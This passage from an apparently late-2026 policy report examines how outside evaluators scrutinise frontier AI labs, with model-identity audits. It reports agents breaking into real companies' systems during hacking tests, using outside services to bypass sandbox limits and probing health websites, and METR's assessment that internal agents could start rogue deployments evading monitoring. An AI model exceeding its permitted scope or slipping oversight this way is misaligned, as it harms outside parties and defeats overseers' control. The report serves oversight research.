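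OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They admit they worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. I trust their counts of agents and messages more than their account of motives, because they could trace messages to the transcripts of the agents that sent them. Their account of motives relies on chains of thought that Sol mostly selected and summarised.

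### Breaches in Irregular's tests

Anthropic's four incidents happened in misconfigured hacking tests that the security firm Irregular had built as a contractor. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was targeting a real company but assumed this was allowed, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An internal research model also broke into real accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In most of Anthropic's replays, however, the model carried on.

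In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because Claude kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

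An outsider with only the transcripts could easily have made the same mistake. To correct it, Anthropic had to experiment on the model itself.

Anthropic's pre-release audits missed this behaviour, and the company now tests for it. It also found that the classifiers on the public Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. The breaches are therefore much better evidence about the models' tendencies than about what a Fable customer would experience.

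METR was due to review both these breaches and AISI's incident, but appears to have published neither review. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information, which is more than OpenAI allowed. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, so if it began when Anthropic announced it in September, the first term ended in early November. AISI said in August that it was still working out the scope of its review with METR. For now, the public accounts of these incidents come almost entirely from the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests.

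### Agents on Australian government sites

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work by Asymmetric Security, a firm that investigates cyberattacks, on reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. The firm had no help from a developer and used only public data, such as archived web requests, a website-scanning service's public reports, and messages that agents had left on a wiki.

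The agents seem to have had research tasks, such as finding prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When they struggled to get the data, they used outside services to bypass their sandbox's limits. They reached an unreleased version of the institute's website and took data from it. As far as the investigators know, all of that data was already public.

Agents also probed the websites of other organizations, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Some looked for exposed files that might hold private information, and one tried to make a US education database return more records than it should. Majid and colleagues found evidence of these attempts but no evidence that any succeeded.

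The investigators learned all this in a weekend, without access to any transcripts. But some of the agents' methods left records that had been erased or that the investigators couldn't reach, so they couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. They also couldn't establish who had set the tasks, though they suggest the work was possibly part of an evaluation. OpenAI could probably answer both questions from its transcripts, and the websites' own access logs could help with the first.

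### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | Who found it | Time to discovery | Where it arose | Could a test of the final model have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | Testing | Yes, if the test allowed out-of-scope action and someone checked for it |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | 2 days from the break-in at Hugging Face; 10 weeks from the first note at OpenAI | Training, then testing | No for the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release |
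| Irregular's tests | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 7 months | Testing | Partly; Anthropic's earlier audits missed it, and two of the four models were not final versions |
| Australian sites | Unclear; outside researchers reported parts of it | Up to 6 months | Unclear, possibly testing | Unclear, because the model is unknown |

None of these incidents is known to have happened while a customer was using a product. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers searched their test records much more thoroughly than anyone is publicly known to have searched customers' records.

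### Did the tests work?

AISI presents its incident as an example of its job, which is to expose dangerous behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. This view has some merit, since the behaviour is now on record, researchers have replayed it, and Anthropic tests new models for it. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot.

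The tests brought out the behaviour but did not detect it. AISI was measuring hacking skill when a security alert happened to go off. Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. Some of Anthropic's transcripts went unexamined for months. If these organisations had looked only at task scores, they would have missed the attacks.

Sceptics answer that the testers produced the behaviour themselves. They told the agents to hack, switched off the safeguards and in many cases set tasks with no permitted solution. Willison says AISI accidentally attacked others while running models with their safety filters off, and AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Out-Law reports the suspicion that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That fits badly with the facts, since Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and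 AISI has no product to sell.

Permissive conditions explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not why some models in Anthropic's replays attacked much more often than others from the same starting point. The Australian case also weakens the sceptics' argument, because those agents seem to have been looking for statistics, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what safeguards they had. The most reasonable interpretation is that the conditions gave the agents an opportunity to attack and the models differed in how readily they took it. None of this provides an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

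In all four cases, at least some agents exceeded their limits after failing to do the task within them. A benchmark made up only of solvable tasks would rarely put an agent in that position. But customers do set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. Anthropic now sets them on purpose in simulated hacking tests, and testers could do the same with ordinary work.

Timing is a harder problem because some models never undergo pre-release tests. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a government tester waiting for pre-deployment access would probably never have received it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, including how training gave rise to the behaviour. That would also cover models that never undergo pre-release tests.

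## What can evaluators working inside a company verify?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. They can examine models that the company never releases, and they can study a model while the company is still training it or while employees are using it. They can also examine the company's procedures, for example by checking whether a warning from one team reaches the people in charge of security.

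Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outsiders need this kind of access because tests of a finished model miss too much. One reason it gives is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested (Apollo Research, 2026). Training records help because they don't depend on how the finished model behaves during a test. If training rewarded an agent thousands of times for answers it got by cheating, the records may show this even if the agent has since learned not to cheat when it suspects a test.

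A developer could study these records itself, and it knows its own training runs better than any outsider. Apollo's essay *we need 3rd party training run assessments* gives two reasons for bringing in outsiders. The developer can't publish sensitive details of its training, so the public has to trust its account of them, whereas an outsider can read the details and publish only the conclusion. Spotting a model that schemes against its developers also takes different skills from building models, and a specialist group could use those skills at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become the norm, rather than an arrangement with one cooperative developer.

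The public would then trust the outsider instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the outsider can see the important evidence and is free to report bad news.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a version of this with four companies before any of them had promised embedded access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

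METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. These categories are close to the claims about capability, tendency and safeguards found in all testing of agents. For evidence, METR ran its own tests on internal and public models, and used the companies' information, system cards, published research and the findings of a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic.

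METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". It did not think the agents could make these deployments robust enough to survive serious security and monitoring, but it expected how robust they could plausibly be to increase substantially within months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster that July partly fits this forecast, though OpenAI had started those agents itself and then lost track of what they were doing.

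METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that it flagged only redactions it considered highly relevant. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

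The terms also favored the companies by letting each one leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with developers and that this affected its decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them, but the lack of criticism of a company in the report is weak evidence that the company was doing well.

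### Checking a developer's argument

An evaluator can also check claims the developer has already made. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed that section using some non-public material and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

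Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

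METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had suggested that the model couldn't do this kind of work in key fields, and there had been no public reports of it doing so. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without that later evidence.

It was useful to judge Anthropic's argument separately from its conclusion. Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but its survey was weak evidence for that claim and would have been equally weak evidence for the same claim about a stronger model. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends reading the original. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have found it harder to see how weak the first argument was.

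An evaluator who has read the private version of a report can judge whether the public version is a fair summary. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of a separate Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Anthropic's August report shows why comparing the two versions is useful. Its public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

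The wording matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether a model has reached a threshold for extra caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What two inside investigations found

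Between 21 July and 11 August, OpenAI let two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the system that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring.

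A small team could do this in three weeks because one demonstrated weakness disproves a claim that the monitor catches everything. Showing that the monitor now works is harder. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. They examined the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. So their findings describe roughly the monitoring OpenAI had during the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers would need another visit to learn how good it is now.

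The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not say what it had removed. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future.

METR's work at Anthropic lasted longer and had a different purpose, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

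METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

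Outsiders could not have produced this estimate, because it relied on scores for unreleased models. They also can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

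Some of the evidence inside a company is also weak because it is self-reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures came from informal polls and interviews. An evaluator with inside access can collect such answers but can't assume they are accurate. METR had criticised Anthropic's February survey for similar reasons.

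### The current schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to letting in independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The two companies have carried this out quite differently.

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is setting up three tiers of access, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval,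 subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

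Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, instead lists these as subjects that Anthropic can redact. That would be a much weaker restriction, because METR could still use the information to reach its conclusions. If Reuters is right, METR can study how Anthropic's own staff use agents but can't read the records of customers' agents. Its findings would then provide little direct evidence about the configurations customers use.

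OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. OpenAI has agreed a separate scope with each:

| Assessor | What it will study |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
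| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and cheating |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine OpenAI's control over them, whether hard tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. If the reasoning would reveal it, then finding no such behaviour in tests or internal use would be stronger evidence that there was none.

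The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI controls some of what goes into them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

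A further rule covers what Apollo learns in conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs itself or OpenAI formally confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted and refused. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models.

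That last restriction is serious because it would stop Transluce from telling the public if it found that an internal-only model behaved like the one in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce could still tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

The schemes compare as follows, using METR's terms at Anthropic and the best-documented terms at OpenAI:

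| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
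| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Disputes | METR can state its disagreement in public | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board's safety committee |

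METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger than those in OpenAI's scheme, except that an OpenAI board committee sees Transluce's full findings even if the public doesn't. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. Some can publish independently, but SecureBio cannot.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays?

Both companies choose who examines them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be gentle if it wants to be invited back. METR acknowledges this incentive in its own relationships with developers.

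On the other hand, METR has published several findings unfavorable to the companies that host it. In February it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. These findings are fairly good evidence that an evaluator chosen by a company can still criticize it. They can't show how often evaluators have withheld criticism, because readers can't see criticism that was never published.

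Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic's standard is harder to apply to Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is also one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture is a commercial consulting firm and presumably charges for its work. How much this matters depends on how large a customer Anthropic is and whether Accenture can publish what it finds. Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and have more limited publication rights.

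Goodfire's position is different again because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it hardly counts as an outside check on the company.

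### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

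Evaluators inside a company can read only a small fraction of its transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its four break-ins. Six people who each read 100 a day would need about 2,200 years to read them all. In a week they could read a random sample of 3,000, and if every one were clean, they could rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would mean 481,000 bad transcripts. To find rarer failures, they need software to choose which transcripts they read, and the software introduces its own errors. METR and Redwood had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

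Krell's objection is strongest against a claim that nothing is wrong. It matters less when evaluators test a specific claim, such as that a monitor catches planted bad actions or that a survey supports a conclusion. Two researchers found several weaknesses at OpenAI, so a small team can be quite effective if it picks its own questions. This is one reason to worry about agreements in which the company sets the scope. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR proposed.

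### Trade secrets

Companies sometimes most want to keep from their rivals the same information that best explains a risk. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks. According to CNA, companies also worry that an evaluator's staff could later take secrets to a competitor. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods, presumably to address this.

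Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has defended the heavy redactions in METR's November report. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would help other developers go faster too, and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He also says METR formed its conclusions with complete independence.

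This is a reasonable defence for details of training methods. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because redactions that protect the public from faster development also protect the company from competition. Readers cannot tell which motive decided a particular case, but METR can, so its right to criticise redactions publicly is more important than a promise from Anthropic to keep them narrow.

Evaluators may need to hide their test questions from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Running a new test on the company's own machines could reveal it to the developer, who might then train on it, even by accident. Working inside a company makes such disclosure harder to avoid.

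Evaluators may also have to delay publication until the company fixes the problems they find. In September, OpenAI listed seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a security hole, but much less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own rules, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

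### Will staff talk, and has OpenAI kept its promise?

Employees often know about problems that no document mentions. In an NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager might well keep quiet. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

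The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees has added to these concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. The NPR story doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, so it isn't evidence that they lost their jobs for helping outsiders. Whatever the reason, other employees may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

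In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Korbak calls this "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Von Arx says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad responds that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokeswoman added that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships.

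Judging by the terms known so far, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, though it still may. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader, deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, and hopes it will lead to the stronger commitment.

### What accords and laws add

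OpenAI links its scheme to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the accord as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the new scheme meets this commitment. If so, the accord requires much less than Altman promised, because a company can comply while choosing its assessors and limiting what they see. The accord is also voluntary.

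Legislation could address some problems that private agreements leave open. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813, another California bill from that year, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and an early version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. State approval would help keep out unqualified or compromised auditors. But if developers could still choose among the approved bodies, those bodies would have a reason to compete by being lenient.

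The European Commission's power under the AI Act to appoint outside experts goes further, but it usually comes too late to cover training runs and internal use.

Courts can also obtain evidence that a company would rather keep private. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state could ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce internal records, including records about models it never released. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors can do that. But lawsuits are slow and deal with past events, so the state would probably learn about a training run long after OpenAI had finished it.

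## What can be checked once an agent is in use?

Even METR's staff at Anthropic reportedly can't see customer data, but some evidence about released agents is public. Before using this evidence, an outsider needs to know whether a service still runs the model that the testers examined.

### Which model is answering?

Customers who request a model by name may not get the same model every time. A developer may update the weights, retune a classifier, or send some requests to another model, as Anthropic does when it passes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Updating the weights could make every earlier test result out of date. Retuning a classifier invalidates the safeguard results but not the capability results. If some requests go to another model, the old results still apply only to the requests that don't.

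Companies that host other developers' models can change them too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host could swap a large model for a smaller one to save money, or reroute requests to another version when the right one is busy. A host could also quantise the model, storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. A quantised model usually scores about as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks, but the change might affect its safety in ways those benchmarks don't measure.

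### Comparing a live service with a reference

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check a model's identity from its text alone. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The test therefore compares collections of answers.

The auditor first picks prompts. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one. The auditor then collects about ten continuations of each snippet from a reference copy of the model and ten from the live service with the same settings.

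Next, the auditor compares pairs of continuations of the same snippet and counts the positions where both have the same token. As an invented example, suppose two continuations from the reference match at 8 of 50 positions on average, and so do two from the live service. If a continuation from the reference and one from the live service also match at 8 positions on average, the distance between the sources is 8 + 8 − (2 × 8) = 0. If they match at only 6, the distance is 8 + 8 − (2 × 6) = 4.

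Chance alone will produce some distance. To find out how much, the auditor can repeatedly split all the continuations at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated distances, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. It also detected a single pass of extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful for safety because an auditor can notice an update without guessing what it was about.

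In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. The test flagged eleven as different from the weights Meta had published. It should wrongly flag a service using the published weights at most 1% of the time, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

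One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this. The code is public, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the audit cheaply.

A failed test shows that the text differs, but this doesn't mean the service has become less safe. The distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding tasks.

### What the comparison misses

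A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised model into answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised model, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. For smaller models, it usually missed the change even when every answer came from the quantised model. Gao and colleagues had found that the test detected the same kind of quantisation well, and it is unclear why the results differ so much.

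A dishonest host could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Other software checks have their own problems, as Cai and colleagues found:

| Check | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise each model's style | About 98% accurate between different models in earlier work, but about 50% for quantised copies | No better than guessing on subtle changes |
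| Ask the model what it is | Under 5% success on details such as its size | The host can tell it to give another name |
| Run a benchmark | A large Llama model scored 78.2%, and its quantised copy 77.8%, on a test of general knowledge | Small differences look like noise |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives to each word | More sensitive than text alone | Needs a reference copy, and hosts can withhold the probabilities |

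The biggest obstacle to checking a closed model such as Claude is that outsiders don't have its weights, so they can't run a trusted copy for comparison. They can save some answers today and repeat the test next month, which may reveal a change, but they can't tell whether today's version is the one AISI tested.

A government tester could solve this by saving answers from the version it examined and comparing them with the public service's answers after launch. CAISI's agreements already cover assessments after release. The saved answers would have to come from a version with its safeguards on, since a helpful-only version's answers would not match the public service's. It is unclear whether either institute does this.

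A request to continue a Wikipedia paragraph is unlikely to set off a hacking classifier or get rerouted to Opus 4.8, so a service could pass the test even after a complete change to its cyber safeguards. An auditor would need prompts close to the line between allowed and blocked requests to detect that change. Because the test compares short pieces of text, it would still provide no evidence about an agent's scaffold or the permissions a customer has given it.

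The method has worked on closed models in one setting, resale, because testers can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports tests of three "shadow" services, which sell access to other companies' models. One sold versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini that could be distinguished from OpenAI's on maths and science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test doesn't certify a service as honest. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer test, evaluated on 16 models, that also estimates what share of requests a service sends to a substitute, which an auditor needs to know when a service mixes models.

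### Checking the hardware instead

Hardware attestation relies on a signed statement from the chip instead of statistics. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the host can't tamper with. The hardware calculates and signs a fingerprint of the software and weights in that environment. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If AISI recorded the fingerprint of the model it tested, customers could confirm they were using the same weights without anyone publishing them.

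Unlike a text comparison, this would detect a change to a single weight. It also seems practical. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, sealing it off reduced total output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with only one. The reduction could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips.

The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the host has to agree to take part. The fingerprint covers only what is inside the sealed environment, so the host can change a classifier that runs on another machine without changing the fingerprint. Changes to the scaffold on a customer's laptop don't affect the fingerprint either.

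### What developers' usage records show

Developers have by far the best evidence of how agents behave in use, because their customers' requests pass through their systems. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the public programming interface that other companies use to build agents. They used a tool designed to find patterns without exposing individual customers. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for the interface they looked at individual tool calls, which makes it harder to tell what a customer's agent was trying to do.

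Anthropic reports that people were leaving Claude Code to work alone for longer. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The typical turn is much shorter. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, though they also interrupted it more often.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports a similar trend among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

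The figures are good evidence that supervision is changing, but they don't show whether the change is safe. A user may intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, or because the user has stopped checking. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would need to have people review a sample of the steps that users let through and publish how many were harmful.

Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person. Users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so the study must have sampled only a small part of what each person did. The sample can show typical use but not how a project develops from start to finish. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of that size would rule out a failure rate above about one session in 130,000, but only if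 someone had looked for failures and could recognise them. Anthropic was mainly studying how people direct the agent.

OpenAI has come closer to publishing a failure rate, with its count of "calculator hacking" in real ChatGPT conversations. But those were mostly chats. The same kind of count for customers' agents would be more useful than any figure on session length.

Outsiders could reproduce very little of Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and other researchers could check that figure because many of the projects are public. A large company could measure turn lengths and approvals in its own logs and see whether its staff follow the same pattern. But only Anthropic can check the totals across all customers. It chose which questions to ask, and it published only aggregates, which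 readers can't trace back to the sessions.

### Agents built on another company's model

Many customers buy an agent from a company that has added its own scaffold, tools and permissions to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and never deal with the model's developer. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition of a project led by the University of Cambridge, examines what such companies disclose. It covers 30 prominent agents available by December 2025, including chat, browser and workplace agents.

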